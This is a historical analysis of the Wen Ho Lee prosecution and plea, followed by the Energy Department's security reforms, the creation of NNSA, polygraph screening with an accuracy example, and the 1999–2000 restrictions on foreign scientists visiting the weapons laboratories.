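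Reno and Freeh told the senators that everything Lee took was Restricted Data at the Secret or Confidential level. They could be right legally, because Restricted Data is classified whatever label a laboratory gives it. But on the most serious charges, prosecutors had to convince a jury that Lee meant to injure the United States or help a foreign country, which was harder to do when his own employer had not treated the files as fully secret.

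Prosecutors had good evidence that Lee knew the files were sensitive. He had set the computer to treat them as unclassified, and he deleted them after the FBI questioned him. Agents also found three classified documents in his office. Somebody had removed their classification markings, in one case by cutting them off every page. This evidence did not establish that Lee wanted to harm the country, and he could just as well have deleted the files to hide that he had broken a rule. In his statement at the plea hearing, Lee said that the file "related to" national defence and that he knew he was not allowed to keep the tape outside X Division, but he did not describe the file as classified.

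### Indictment and solitary confinement

The FBI arrested Lee on 10 December 1999. A grand jury had indicted him on 59 counts, none of them for espionage. Thirty-nine were under the Atomic Energy Act and carried a maximum penalty of life imprisonment.

American defendants normally stay free until trial unless a judge finds that no conditions of release would be safe. Stephen Younger, who ran the nuclear weapons programme at Los Alamos, testified that in the wrong hands the files could "change the global strategic balance". John Kelly, the US attorney for New Mexico, warned that foreign agents might abduct Lee. Robert Messemer, the lead FBI agent, said that house arrest would endanger the bureau's unarmed surveillance staff. On 30 December Judge James Parker ordered Lee to remain in jail but urged the government to ease the conditions of his detention.

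Lee spent nine months in solitary confinement in Santa Fe. At first he could leave his cell for only one hour a week, to see his family, and guards shackled him whenever he was outside it. Reno and Freeh said that the restrictions were meant to stop him from sending a message about the missing tapes. They added that officials had arranged weekend exercise and a Mandarin-speaking agent so that he could speak Mandarin with his family, and that he had met with his lawyers on more than 90 days, for up to six hours a day.

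The Senate Judiciary Subcommittee found the security argument hard to believe. The government had known about the downloads since March 1999, yet it left Lee free until December and did not seek electronic surveillance of his communications. The senators reasoned that if one phrase to a relative could endanger the country, officials should have been listening. They asked whether the harsh treatment was meant to force a confession.

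### How the prosecution weakened

At a second detention hearing in August 2000, Messemer corrected his earlier testimony. He had misstated what Lee told the colleague whose computer he borrowed, and overstated the evidence that Lee sent letters seeking jobs abroad. Reno and Freeh maintained that other evidence showed Lee did send such letters, but acknowledged that the errors had damaged the agent's credibility.

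Experts for the defence also testified that much of the material was already public. The government objected that the experts had not examined the tapes, but it could rebut them fully only by disclosing more secrets. Parker gave weight to their testimony and ordered Lee's release, though an appeals court put the order on hold.

The prosecutors' larger problem was that a trial could force them to disclose secrets. The Classified Information Procedures Act lets a judge decide before trial which secrets the defence may use. Parker's first rulings under the act favoured Lee, and officials expected that they would have to reveal weapons information in open court. They had already decided not to accept disclosure on that scale. Lawyers use the term "graymail" for the pressure a defendant creates by insisting on using secrets in his defence, which makes the government choose between exposing them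 and giving up the charges.

### The plea and the judge's apology

Under an agreement reached on 13 September 2000, Lee pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully keeping a tape of national defence information, and the government dropped the other 58. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000), the sentencing guidelines would ordinarily have called for 37 to 41 months in prison. Lee received 278 days, which he had already served, with no fine or probation. In return, he agreed to ten days of questioning under oath and to answer further enquiries for a year.

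The agreement also let the government ask him to take another polygraph test, although both sides acknowledged that experts might interpret the result differently. Parker said that, after what had happened in the case, he certainly agreed.

The judge then told Lee that he had committed a serious crime and deserved punishment, that a jury might have convicted him, and that 278 days was not an unjust sentence. But he also said that Lee had been "terribly wronged" by the conditions of his detention, and that the executive branch had misled the court. He said senior officials had "embarrassed our entire nation", and he apologised to Lee.

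Parker could not understand why prosecutors who had called Lee an extreme danger now agreed to release him almost without restrictions. He noted that the government had been about to hand over many documents for his private review, and that the plea made this unnecessary. In *Statement by FBI Director Louis J. Freeh Concerning Wen Ho Lee Case*, Freeh said instead that serious bargaining had started four weeks earlier, before the latest bail hearings, and that the government accepted the plea because it offered a way to find out what had happened to the missing material.

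A similar deal may have been available at the outset. On the day of the indictment, Lee's lawyer offered to explain the tapes and have Lee take a polygraph test. Prosecutors said the lawyer later withdrew the offer, and Reno and Freeh said Lee had attached unacceptable conditions. Lee spent nine months in jail before the final agreement, which the senators judged only marginally better for tracing the tapes than what the government could have had in December 1999.

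### Who was to blame

Bellows's team conducted about 170 interviews, finished its report in May 2000 and made 42 recommendations. It held the FBI mainly responsible for an investigation it called "deeply and fundamentally flawed" in almost every important respect. The FBI responded in *Statement of Assistant Director John E. Collingwood* that the reviewers had examined only part of one investigation, and that the bureau's persistence had led to the indictment. The public saw a censored version of the report in 2001.

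The subcommittee agreed about the FBI but was less critical of DOE. It noted that the department, in its inquiry, had named the Lees as the most logical suspects without excluding others, and had urged the FBI to take over. By then Congress had changed the procedures for espionage cases through the Counterintelligence Reform Act of 2000.

### Did investigators single Lee out for his ethnicity?

Lee believed that investigators had singled him out because of his ethnicity. Robert Vrooman, a former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, supported him, saying that they had ignored white scientists with comparable contacts in China. Vrooman had worked on the case, but he also had a reason to attack it, because Energy Secretary Bill Richardson had recommended disciplining him for his part in it.

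Ethnicity did enter the FBI's reasoning. The 1997 surveillance request relied partly on the claim that Chinese intelligence concentrated on recruiting ethnic Chinese abroad and encouraged them to visit the "homeland", so investigators counted the Lees' holidays in China as relevant. The claim may well be true, but it applied to every Chinese American at the laboratory and was of very little help in judging whether any one of them was a spy.

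Reno and Freeh denied that Lee's ancestry had played any part in the investigation, the charges or his detention. Gehrke (2001) reported in *Lee Not Targeted Due to Race, According to Attorney General's Review* that Bellows's team had found no merit in the allegation of bias in DOE's selection of the Lees, which contradicted other officials' assertions. The senators also called the claim unfounded and said that Lee's conduct had justified suspicion.

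The government has the stronger case on whether it should have investigated Lee. The 1982 telephone call, the false answers that followed and the unreported contact would have justified an inquiry into anyone with his access. They do not explain why the FBI investigated nobody else over the W88 leak. Bellows's team attributed this to DOE's misleading report and the bureau's failure to check it.

The government's reasons for prosecuting Lee remain less clear. His lawyers had argued that the prosecution was selective, and Parker had ordered the government to produce related documents, including a DOE task force's report on racial profiling. The plea ended the case before the court could rule on the claim. Parker said that he did not know the real reasons for the government's conduct and that the plea agreement would keep them from becoming public.

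### A serious breach, unusually punished

Even without proof of spying, Lee's conduct was a grave violation. He deliberately gathered a nearly complete set of weapons design tools, left it for years on a network that outsiders might have entered, and made portable copies that investigators could not find. He also lied to the FBI and destroyed evidence. Parker noted that nobody had seriously disputed the copying, only the reason for it. The senators harshly criticized the government but accepted its description of the files as extremely sensitive and thought only luck could have kept them out of the wrong hands.

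Other people who mishandled secrets fared better than Lee. John Deutch, a former CIA director, had kept classified files on unsecured computers at home. The Justice Department declined to prosecute him in 1999, and President Clinton pardoned him in January 2001. James Smith, a former FBI agent in Los Angeles, faced charges of gross negligence in handling defence documents after investigators found classified papers at the home of an informant with whom he was having an affair. In 2004 he pleaded guilty only to concealing the relationship and kept his pension.

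These comparisons are limited because neither man had assembled a library of warhead designs, and prosecutors could reasonably treat Wen Ho Lee's case as worse. Ethnicity also doesn't explain every difference. Peter Lee, who was also born in Taiwan, admitted giving secrets to Chinese scientists and spent a year in a halfway house. But the contrast with Peter Lee also makes the government's approach harder to defend. Nobody had shown that Wen Ho Lee gave anything to anyone, yet he faced 39 possible life sentences and spent nine months in isolation before the government settled for a single count. The Nation's *No Defense* suggested that his lawyers might have accepted that charge before the indictment.

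### The privacy settlement

Lee also sued the government for leaking his name and personal information to the press before it had charged him. His lawyers wanted reporters to identify their sources, and the reporters refused. In June 2006, shortly before the Supreme Court was due to decide whether to hear the dispute, Lee settled for about $1.6 million. The government paid $895,000 on condition that Lee use it only for legal fees and taxes, because it would not pay anything that looked like damages. Five news organisations, which were not defendants in the suit, paid the rest.

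## New controls on laboratory staff, 1999–2006

Wen Ho Lee had moved weapons codes onto portable tapes with a few typed commands and a borrowed tape drive. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson began tightening computer security nine days after Los Alamos dismissed Lee. By the end of 1999, Congress had voted to create a new agency to oversee the weapons laboratories, and DOE had begun giving lie-detector tests to staff who were not suspected of wrongdoing.

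### The stand-down and the computer rules

On 17 March 1999 Richardson announced an $8 million computer-security package. On 2 April he ordered a stand-down of all classified computing at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. He lifted it two weeks later and said in a Department of Energy statement that "strong barriers" now prevented the kind of transfer that had occurred at Los Alamos.

A larger package followed on 11 May. Its main element, according to the Department of Energy's *Richardson Unveils Security Reform Package* (1999), was an Office of Security and Emergency Operations, with authority over security policy and computer security throughout the department. Richardson told reporters that he would call its head "the czar" and wanted a retired general for the job. He chose Eugene Habiger. Utt's *Improving Security at the Department of Energy's Weapons Labs* (1999), a critique published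 by the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, reports that Habiger accidentally disclosed classified information about nuclear weapons in a speech to 200 people on his first visit to Sandia.

The Department of Energy (1999) also said that it would ask Congress for another $50 million over two years for computer security. These were the main measures of that spring:

| Date | Measure | Purpose |
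|---|---|---|
| 17 March 1999 | $8 million for firewalls, intrusion detection and response teams | Keep hackers out and help the FBI trace them |
| March 1999 | Polygraph screening of about 800 people | Deter leaks and learn of them sooner |
| 2 April 1999 | Two-week stand-down of classified computing | Strengthen computer security before work resumed |
| 11 May 1999 | Central security office under one chief | Bring scattered security functions together |
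| 11 May 1999 | Random audits of computer users, and controls on removable disks and drives | Detect misuse and stop staff from carrying files out |
| 11 May 1999 | "Zero tolerance" security policy | Make clear that DOE would excuse no violation |
| By June 1999 | Warning banners on all computers | Tell users that the government could search the machine |
| By June 1999 | Compulsory reports of substantive contact with people from sensitive countries | Bring approaches by foreign spies to light |

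"Zero tolerance" was hard to enforce because laboratory staff did not work for the government. When Richardson wanted three Los Alamos employees disciplined over security failures, he could only recommend it to their employer, the University of California.

### Which measures addressed the copying

Lee had copied data to tape by both routes, through the open network in 1993–94 and directly from a secure computer in 1997, so the controls on disks and drives came closest to preventing a repeat. "We're placing controls on people so they can't walk out with disks," Richardson said in the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Dept. to Tighten Nuclear Labs' Security*. But in June the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reported that a dishonest employee could still download weapons secrets to a tape and walk out with it. The board doubted that money was the obstacle, since DOE had a budget of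 $18 billion a year. Richardson's claim about strong barriers could still have been true, because he was talking about transfers from classified to unclassified systems. Those barriers may have worked while the tape drives on secure machines remained open to abuse.

Firewalls dealt with a different danger, outsiders reaching files over the internet. Daukantas reported in *Energy labs tighten up* that by March 1999 a firewall shielded most of the open servers at Los Alamos, and that even laboratory staff then needed a one-time password or a smart card to open files. These controls made theft by an outsider less likely, but they could not stop a cleared employee from putting secret files on the open network.

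Accounts differed on how well the laboratory had separated the two networks. Chris Mechels, the former Los Alamos computer specialist, said that from about 1980 to 1995 secret and open files had shared one storage system, divided only by partitions. A laboratory spokesman told Daukantas that the networks had always been physically separate. Physical separation would not have stopped Lee, because he transferred the files between the networks through an approved machine.

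Audits and monitoring could catch bulk copying, provided that somebody acted on the results. The 1993 warning about Lee had led to no action, and extra monitoring would produce more warnings but not necessarily more staff to read them. Staff could also carry out monitoring orders in ways that achieved little. One weapons laboratory, told to check outgoing email for secrets, checked the messages but not the attached files.

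The warning banners on every screen made it less likely that confusion over consent would again keep the FBI from searching an employee's computer, as it had in Lee's case.

None of these measures could show which cleared employees deserved trust. Lee had a clearance and a legitimate reason to use weapons codes, so access rules alone would not have excluded him. DOE hoped polygraph screening would help with this problem.

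### The Rudman report

Ten days after Lee's dismissal, President Clinton asked his intelligence advisory board to review security at the weapons laboratories. Warren Rudman chaired a panel of four, with Ann Caracristi, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency; Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist who had advised the government on defence; and Stephen Friedman, a former chairman of Goldman Sachs. In about three months they and their staff interviewed more than 100 witnesses and visited five sites. They presented their findings to Clinton on 13 June and released them the next day, according to the Arms Control Association's *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*, which took its title from the panel's report.

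The panel found fairly little wrong with the fences and guards. DOE's inspector general had complained in 1996 that Los Alamos owned more than four weapons for every armed officer. The problems were in the handling of people and information. Background investigations could take years, and the laboratories periodically declared thousands of classified documents lost. Some foreign nationals on temporary assignments had supervised employees with security clearances.

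Some of the evidence was only weeks old. At one weapons laboratory, a safe containing Restricted Data was unsecured in an area that foreign nationals often used, and guards had not checked it since August 1998. A mid-level official reportedly implied that this was not a real lapse, because anyone opening the safe had to jiggle the lock. Elsewhere, foreign nationals living off site could dial into a laboratory's unclassified networks without being monitored.

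These examples are good evidence of carelessness, but not of theft. The panel acknowledged that the record did not prove who had taken what, and it criticised both Congress and the administration for "simplification and hyperbole". It instead based its case for reorganisation on the claim that DOE had known about such problems for decades and could not fix them.

### Why the panel thought DOE could not reform itself

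Rudman and his colleagues argued that officials at DOE and the laboratories defeated reforms by outlasting the people who ordered them. The department had had nine secretaries in 22 years. In December 1990 a task force appointed by Secretary James Watkins recommended an overhaul of security, but nearly all of it lapsed after a new administration arrived two years later. Charles Curtis, the deputy secretary, drew up another list of reforms in late 1996, which also lapsed when he left.

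Clinton's directive of February 1998 met resistance too. Officials argued over whether the counterintelligence programme should cover every DOE laboratory or only the weapons laboratories, and some refused to help carry it out, saying it would not work. DOE accepted polygraph testing only after the national security adviser and the director of the CIA personally intervened. Richardson's computer stand-down in April 1999 also met great resistance, and officials then fought over who could approve turning the computers back on.

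The panel also blamed the department's structure. When its members asked senior officials whom they reported to, the usual answer was "It depends." DOE's Albuquerque office had about 1,300 government employees overseeing Sandia, Los Alamos and other contractors. The National Reconnaissance Office, which buys and operates American spy satellites, managed more than 1,000 contracts with about 250 contract officers. The panel acknowledged that building satellites differs from designing warheads, but it thought the satellite agency had the better system because its managers were responsible for security in their own projects and included the cost in each project's budget.

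The panel praised Richardson's energy and most of his measures, but concluded that the department was "incapable of reforming itself" in a lasting way and expected his successor to care less about security. It also said Richardson had overstated the case when he recently assured Americans that their nuclear secrets were safe. DOE's first counterintelligence inspections of the major weapons laboratories gave the panel some support. The House Intelligence Committee later reported that only Livermore had passed.

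The history of abandoned reforms is strong evidence that they did not survive a change of leadership, but weaker evidence that a new agency would do better, since the same people would work there. Rudman and his colleagues wrote that reorganisation might be necessary but would almost certainly not be enough, and that the attitudes of laboratory staff would matter more than any law or management chart.

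### The proposal for a separate agency

The panel wanted to move nuclear weapons work into a new agency, which could either run its own affairs inside DOE, as the National Security Agency does within the Defense Department, or be wholly independent, like NASA. The members disagreed about which model was better, but they agreed that the Defense Department should never control the laboratories, because they thought the old decision to keep weapons research in civilian hands still made sense.

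Under either model, the agency's director would serve for at least five years, so officials could not simply wait for a replacement. The agency would have its own budget, lawyers and inspector general. Its own security and counterintelligence chiefs would write the rules for the laboratories, and DOE's field offices would lose their role there. If a contractor fell short on security, the agency would withhold part of its fee, a milder penalty than cancelling the whole contract.

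Drell, the panel's physicist, told senators that excellent science and excellent security were "not an either/or proposition". In testimony excerpted in the American Institute of Physics's *Science and Security at the Weapons Labs* (1999), he opposed cutting weapons scientists off from outside researchers and said that countries which supported free inquiry had done better than those that isolated their scientists. The panel said NASA and DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, had combined good research with respectable security, and called the contrast with DOE a controlled experiment "of a sort". But the comparison cannot show that structure made the difference, because NASA and DARPA also differed from the weapons laboratories in their secrets, their staff and the foreign spies they attracted.

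### How Congress created NNSA

Senators Pete Domenici and Jon Kyl had already proposed a semi-autonomous nuclear agency within DOE, and the panel's findings increased support for their plan. Richardson opposed it at first, then reluctantly endorsed it in early July after the White House signalled that it might not back him. In August he announced that he would recommend a veto of the final version.

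House and Senate negotiators had by then agreed to create the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) through the annual defence bill, which became law that autumn. The agency began work in March 2000. The House Armed Services Committee's *Preventing Nuclear Espionage* (1999) describes the new structure, which the committee promised would have "unambiguous lines of authority and responsibility". An administrator, who was also an under secretary of energy, would run the weapons programme and answer directly to the Secretary of Energy. The directors of the weapons laboratories would report to the administrator through a deputy for defence programmes.

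The lines of authority became shorter for weapons work, but security was more complicated. The panel had wanted the new agency's security and counterintelligence chiefs to write their own rules, but Congress left policy with the Secretary of Energy and gave NNSA the job of carrying it out. DOE therefore kept a counterintelligence office to set policy, while NNSA had a separate one to apply it at the laboratories. Habiger's office, created months earlier to oversee security across the department, now also had a counterpart inside NNSA.

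Formally, a new rule about computers at Los Alamos would pass from the secretary's security staff to the NNSA administrator, then to the deputy for defence programmes, and then to a laboratory director employed by the University of California. If the rule failed, each could reasonably blame another, because the secretary was responsible for the policy but the administrator ran the laboratories and could not rewrite it.

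Critics had predicted some of this. Victor Rezendes of GAO told Congress that the reorganisation plans would clarify some lines of authority but were piecemeal and could have unintended effects. Donald Kettl, a specialist in government management at the University of Wisconsin, thought that a semi-independent agency would not strengthen DOE's weak links with its field operations. Utt went further, arguing that the plan would leave the laboratories to supervise themselves. That was an exaggeration, since the law placed the administrator under the secretary's "authority, direction, and control", but he had a point about contractors, because creating NNSA did not make laboratory employees government employees. A commission under John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defence, later examined how the arrangement had worked.

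### Polygraph screening begins and grows

DOE had long used the polygraph to investigate particular incidents, but had never used it to screen people who were not under suspicion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the department began screening in March 1999 with about 800 federal and contractor employees in high-risk programmes. Examiners asked them about espionage, sabotage, terrorism, unauthorised disclosure of secrets, unauthorised foreign contacts, and deliberate damage to or malicious misuse of government systems.

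DOE said the polygraph tests would deter leaks and reveal them earlier, speed up temporary clearances, and let employees under suspicion clear their names quickly. The law barred DOE from punishing anyone solely because of a polygraph result unless it had made reasonable efforts to check the answer by other means.

In August 1999 the department proposed raising the number to 3,000 by adding contractor employees with access to its most sensitive information. That autumn Congress made the programme compulsory and extended it to about 13,000 people.

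An employees' society at Livermore collected 466 electronic signatures from weapons laboratory workers on a petition against the tests. In December Richardson said that testing 800 people would meet the department's needs and that he would ask Congress to change the law. Congress instead widened the programme again in 2000, adding employees with access to specially protected intelligence. By 2003 the rules potentially covered more than 20,000 people.

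### What the scientists objected to

The scientists' main complaint was that the polygraph did not work well enough. The examiner asks important questions and comparison questions, and treats a stronger physical reaction to the important ones as a sign of lying. But someone telling the truth can react the same way for fear of being disbelieved.

In 2001 Congress told DOE to design a new polygraph programme that took account of a scientific review already under way. The National Research Council published the review as *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which used 57 studies to measure accuracy. All of them involved specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and most of the relevant research was too weak to have met the usual standard for federal science funding. Specific-incident tests distinguished lies from truth much better than chance, though far from perfectly. The reviewers thought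 screening would almost certainly be less accurate.

Polygraph screening can misjudge honest people partly because its questions are vague. Unlike "Did you take the file home yesterday?", the question "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" may have no clear answer, especially for a scientist who discusses both secret and open physics. An honest person might worry about a conversation years earlier and react as though lying. The reviewers also found evidence suggesting that truthful people who belong to stigmatised groups, or whom others already believe guilty, can react in ways that resemble deception. This was an uncomfortable finding at the weapons laboratories, where suspicion had fallen on Chinese American staff.

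Subjects can deliberately alter the reactions that a polygraph records, so a guilty person might pass the test. A trained spy would have the motive and the help to learn how. In some laboratory experiments, liars had passed this way.

The questions were also poorly suited to detecting what Lee was known to have done. A person who had copied secret files but given them to nobody could truthfully deny espionage and unauthorised disclosure. Only the question about malicious misuse of government systems came close to covering the copying, and someone who thought of the tapes as backups could deny that too. Examiners had also disagreed about how to read Lee's own polygraph charts.

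The American Polygraph Association, the largest body of American examiners, defended polygraph screening by citing 80 research projects since 1980 that put accuracy between 80% and 98%. It acknowledged that most of the projects concerned specific incidents, but saw no reason to expect screening to be much less accurate. The Redmond Panel, a group of experts who reviewed DOE counterintelligence for the House Intelligence Committee in 2000, accepted that the results were not definitive, but considered polygraphs an essential part of a wider programme.

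### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Even a fairly accurate polygraph test is hard to use for screening when almost everyone who takes it is innocent. The National Research Council illustrated the problem with a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 that includes 10 spies. Examiners must choose how strong a reaction counts as a failure, and a lower threshold catches more spies but also fails more innocent people.

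The example assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, which measures how well a test separates liars from truthful people across all possible cutoffs. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

| Setting | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who fail | Innocent people who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| Set to spare the innocent | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

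With the first setting, the test catches 8 of the 10 spies, but 1,606 people fail altogether. The chance that any one of them is a spy is therefore 8 ÷ 1,606, or about 0.5%. Investigators would have to clear roughly 200 innocent employees for every spy they found.

With the second setting, only 41 people fail, and 2 of them are spies, so a failure is much stronger evidence of spying. However, the other 8 spies pass and keep their access. This version of the test classifies more than 99.5% of the workforce correctly, but trusting everyone without testing would be right about 99.9% of them, because only 10 people in 10,000 are spies.

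The test fails far more innocent people than spies because spies are so rare. In the first setting, it wrongly fails 16% of the 9,990 innocent people, or about 1,600, and correctly fails 80% of the 10 spies, or 8. At the same rates, testing the 13,000 people whom Congress designated in 1999 would fail about 2,100 innocent employees. Nobody knows how many spies worked at the laboratories, but if there were fewer than one in a thousand, there would be even more innocent people failed for each spy caught.

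The assumed accuracy was also generous. The National Research Council found a median accuracy index of 0.86 in laboratory data, mostly from tests about specific incidents, and expected real screening to be less accurate than those tests. Even if the polygraph association's best figure of 98% applied equally to spies and innocent people, the test would catch nearly all 10 spies, but about 200 innocent employees would also fail.

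Screening for rare diseases also produces many false positives, but doctors can usually give the people who test positive a second, more accurate test. The reviewers pointed out that no such test exists for spying, so a failed polygraph can lead only to a long investigation that may never establish whether the person is a spy.

### DOE's reply and the retreat from mass testing

*Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), the news release for a National Academies review, said that the government should not rely on polygraphs to find spies among current or prospective employees. The reviewers accepted that the tests might deter some people from breaking rules and prompt others to confess. Those benefits come from people's belief in the polygraph, so it need not be accurate to produce them. The same belief could do harm if managers relied on passed tests and relaxed other precautions.

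In April 2003 DOE nevertheless proposed to keep the programme. Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham said that Congress had told him to minimise the risk of leaks, and that DOE used a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, never as the basis for a decision about someone's job. The reviewers had recommended that use for any agency that insisted on screening.

Abraham's reply addressed the danger of punishing innocent people because of a polygraph chart, but not the danger of spies passing the test. DOE's programme failed only a small percentage of the people tested, which put it closer to the second setting in the example than to the first. The National Research Council had warned that programmes of this kind would miss most serious offenders who did not confess. Deterrence was a stronger argument for keeping the tests, but it did not obviously require testing 20,000 people.

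Both of New Mexico's senators objected. Jeff Bingaman, a Democrat, warned that an inaccurate test could create a false sense of confidence. Domenici, a Republican, called the system an affront. In September 2003 Kyle McSlarrow, the deputy secretary, told Congress that he had recommended cutting the number of people subject to the tests to about 4,500. He also wanted some random testing, citing the reviewers' opinion that unpredictable tests probably deter people better than scheduled ones.

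DOE published a narrower proposal in January 2005 and adopted a final rule in the autumn of 2006. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department would now require a polygraph test in five situations:

- A counterintelligence review suggested that an employee or applicant might have hidden foreign ties or similar problems.
- An employee was to take part in work with another agency that required the test.
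- An agency to which an employee was moving asked DOE to administer one.
- DOE selected the employee for a random counterintelligence review.
- DOE was investigating a specific incident.

The rule also required video and audio recordings of every examination. DOE could consider the results when deciding whether to give someone access to secrets, but could not deny access based on the results alone.

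The department described this as testing only for "specific cause". That description fitted the first and last situations well but not random selection, since a person chosen at random has given no cause for suspicion. Screening therefore continued on a smaller scale. DOE expected to test between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2006–07, fewer than the 20,000 the earlier rules might have covered but about three times the 800 it began with in 1999.

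## Restrictions on foreign scientists and their effect on collaboration, 1999–2001

The polygraph tests and computer audits of 1999 covered people with access to secrets. Congress also restricted access to the weapons laboratories for many foreign scientists who did unclassified work there. From 4 November 1999 to 12 October 2000, citizens of sensitive countries could enter the non-public parts of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia only under an exemption or a waiver.

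### The bills of spring 1999

On 27 April 1999, Senator Richard Shelby of Alabama, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced a bill to keep citizens of sensitive countries out of the three laboratories. The American Institute of Physics's *Bill Introduced to Prohibit Visits by Some Scientists to Three DOE Labs* (1999) gives its wording. A House bill, the *Department of Energy Foreign Visitors Program Moratorium Act of 1999*, had the same aim. The House Science Committee also adopted an amendment by Representative George Nethercutt, described in *From the Hill* (1999) in Issues in Science and Technology.

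| Measure | Where the ban applied | How long | Waivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelby's bill | Any part of the three weapons laboratories | No end date in the text | Case by case, with ten days' notice to Congress |
| House moratorium bill | Any part of a national laboratory | Until Congress passed another law | Case by case |
| Nethercutt amendment | Classified laboratory facilities | Until DOE had put new safeguards in place | With a written justification to Congress |
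| Law as enacted | Non-public areas of the three weapons laboratories | Until 45 days after officials certified the visitor programme | Case by case, reported to Congress afterwards |

On 9 June, the full House voted 429 to 0 to pass a package of security measures from Christopher Cox and Norman Dicks, the senior Democrat on Cox's committee. The package included a moratorium likely to last only a few months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Legislation to Boost National Security* (1999). Members voted 266 to 159 against a two-year ban, after opponents argued that it would impede exchanges that helped the United States stay ahead in science.

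The package also took $8.6 million from contractors' travel funds to pay for counterintelligence work on computer security, according to the text printed in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2000* (1999). This would have left laboratory scientists with less money to visit colleagues elsewhere at a time when fewer colleagues could visit them.

### How the law worked

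Congress enacted the moratorium that autumn, in the defence act that also created NNSA. The provision combined a lasting rule with a temporary ban and was later codified in the U.S. Code as *Restrictions on access to national laboratories by foreign visitors from sensitive countries*.

Under the lasting rule, the Secretary of Energy had to complete a background review before admitting any citizen or agent of a sensitive country to a non-public area. DOE had already started to do this. On 14 July 1999, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson announced that the stricter procedures he had already applied at DOE's most sensitive sites would cover the whole department (Department of Energy, *Richardson Toughens Requirements for Unclassified Foreign Visits and Assignments*, 1999). After the new law, DOE could no longer exempt a laboratory from the checks, as it had done for Los Alamos and Sandia in 1994.

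The temporary ban kept out even people who had passed a review. It could end no earlier than 3 January 2000. After that it would continue until 45 days after DOE's counterintelligence chief, the FBI director and the CIA director had each certified that the visitor programme:

- followed DOE's own rules on sensitive information and counterintelligence;
- followed presidential directives on the same subjects;
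- had adequate protections against the accidental release of Restricted Data and other sensitive information;
- posed no undue risk to national security.

Richardson sent the certifications to Congress on 28 August 2000, according to the Arms Control Association's *Foreign Visits to U.S. Nuclear Labs to Resume* (2000), so the ban ended on 12 October, after more than eleven months.

Congress made some large exceptions to the ban. It exempted foreign nationals who were already employees or assignees on 5 October 1999, provided they had undergone a background review. It also exempted work with former Soviet states on reducing the threat from their weapons, and DOE's programme for protecting nuclear materials. Visitors on those programmes still needed a background review, and a slow review could delay a meeting.

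The Arms Control Association reported that the law also prohibited contact with laboratory scientists and use of the laboratories' computers, but the statute mentions only admission to the laboratories. Either DOE applied the law more broadly than its text required, or the report was mistaken.

### Waivers without a public count

Under Shelby's bill, the secretary would have had to show that a visitor was "necessary for" national security and tell Congress before the visit. The enacted law required only that the visit be "in the interest of" national security, and it had the secretary report each month's waivers by the seventh day of the following month. Congress returned to advance notice in its 2025 ban, which requires 30 days' notice under the U.S. Code section *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors*.

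The monthly reports were classified, and no public source gives the number of waivers. The Arms Control Association says only that the number was limited. In a September 2000 speech, *The New Security Environment*, President Clinton's science adviser, Neal Lane, said that Richardson had issued a waiver every time he was asked for one.

Even if Lane was right, a perfect approval rate is weak evidence of how many visits the ban prevented. Each waiver needed a detailed justification, and only the secretary or his counterintelligence chief could grant it. A physicist who wanted a colleague from Moscow or Beijing to give a seminar might reasonably have decided not to request a waiver, and that visit would not be recorded as a refusal.

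### The case for a halt

Shelby argued that Congress could not wait for DOE to reform itself. His committee had provided extra money and ordered reviews year after year, he said, but DOE had not heeded its warnings. He welcomed the new security measures of 1999 but feared they would take years to carry out. He conceded that a moratorium might seem draconian, but said that until the measures were in place, "we must err on the side of caution."

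DOE's record supported him. Los Alamos and Sandia had checked about one in twenty visitors from sensitive countries, and officials had let several earlier reforms lapse. Harvard's Belfer Center judged that worries about lax security "were not entirely unjustified". A ban that lasted until outside officials certified the programme also gave DOE a strong reason to complete the reforms, which earlier recommendations had not done.

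The Cox committee had argued that scientific visits gave Chinese spies cover. In January 1999 it recommended that the inspectors general of five departments and agencies examine the risks of laboratory exchanges with China and report by 1 July (reproduced in Arms Control Association, *Nuclear Weapons-Related Recommendations of the Cox Committee*, 1999). The House voted for a moratorium three weeks before that deadline. The committee's allegations concerned China, but the moratorium covered every country on DOE's list, including Russia, India, Israel and Taiwan.

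### The case against it

Richardson attacked the proposals in a speech to the National Research Council's governing board on 12 May, excerpted in the American Institute of Physics's *Energy Secretary Richardson on Securing the National Labs* (1999). His most specific example was computer codes that describe the structure of atoms. Scientists abroad had written some of the best of these codes, and hundreds of physicists around the world had openly tested and improved them before the weapons laboratories adapted them for secret work. He said that isolating laboratory scientists from these colleagues would deprive the weapons programme of the best science and make it harder to recruit young researchers.

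Richardson also said that the moratorium proposed in bills before Congress would bring work abroad "to a halt". Laboratory staff were securing plutonium and highly enriched uranium in Russia, installing detectors at Russian airports to catch nuclear smugglers, and stabilising spent reactor fuel in North Korea. The final law exempted most of the Russian work, probably because of objections like his. It also let American physicists keep exchanging unclassified codes with foreign colleagues by email or at universities, so it probably harmed that collaboration less than he had warned.

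After the House vote in June, he objected even to a two-month ban, saying that visiting scientists would have to go home and might never return. Congress answered this objection too, by exempting people already at the laboratories.

In their *Statement on Scientific Openness and National Security* of 21 May 1999, the presidents of the National Academy of Sciences, the National Academy of Engineering and the Institute of Medicine wrote that new restrictions would "almost certainly" lead other countries to limit American access to their laboratories in return (Alberts, Wulf and Shine, 1999). The United States would then know less about those laboratories' work and have less influence over it. The presidents recommended "high fences around narrow areas", a principle from a 1995 review of DOE's secrecy rules, which meant guarding a few important secrets very closely and relaxing controls on the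 rest.

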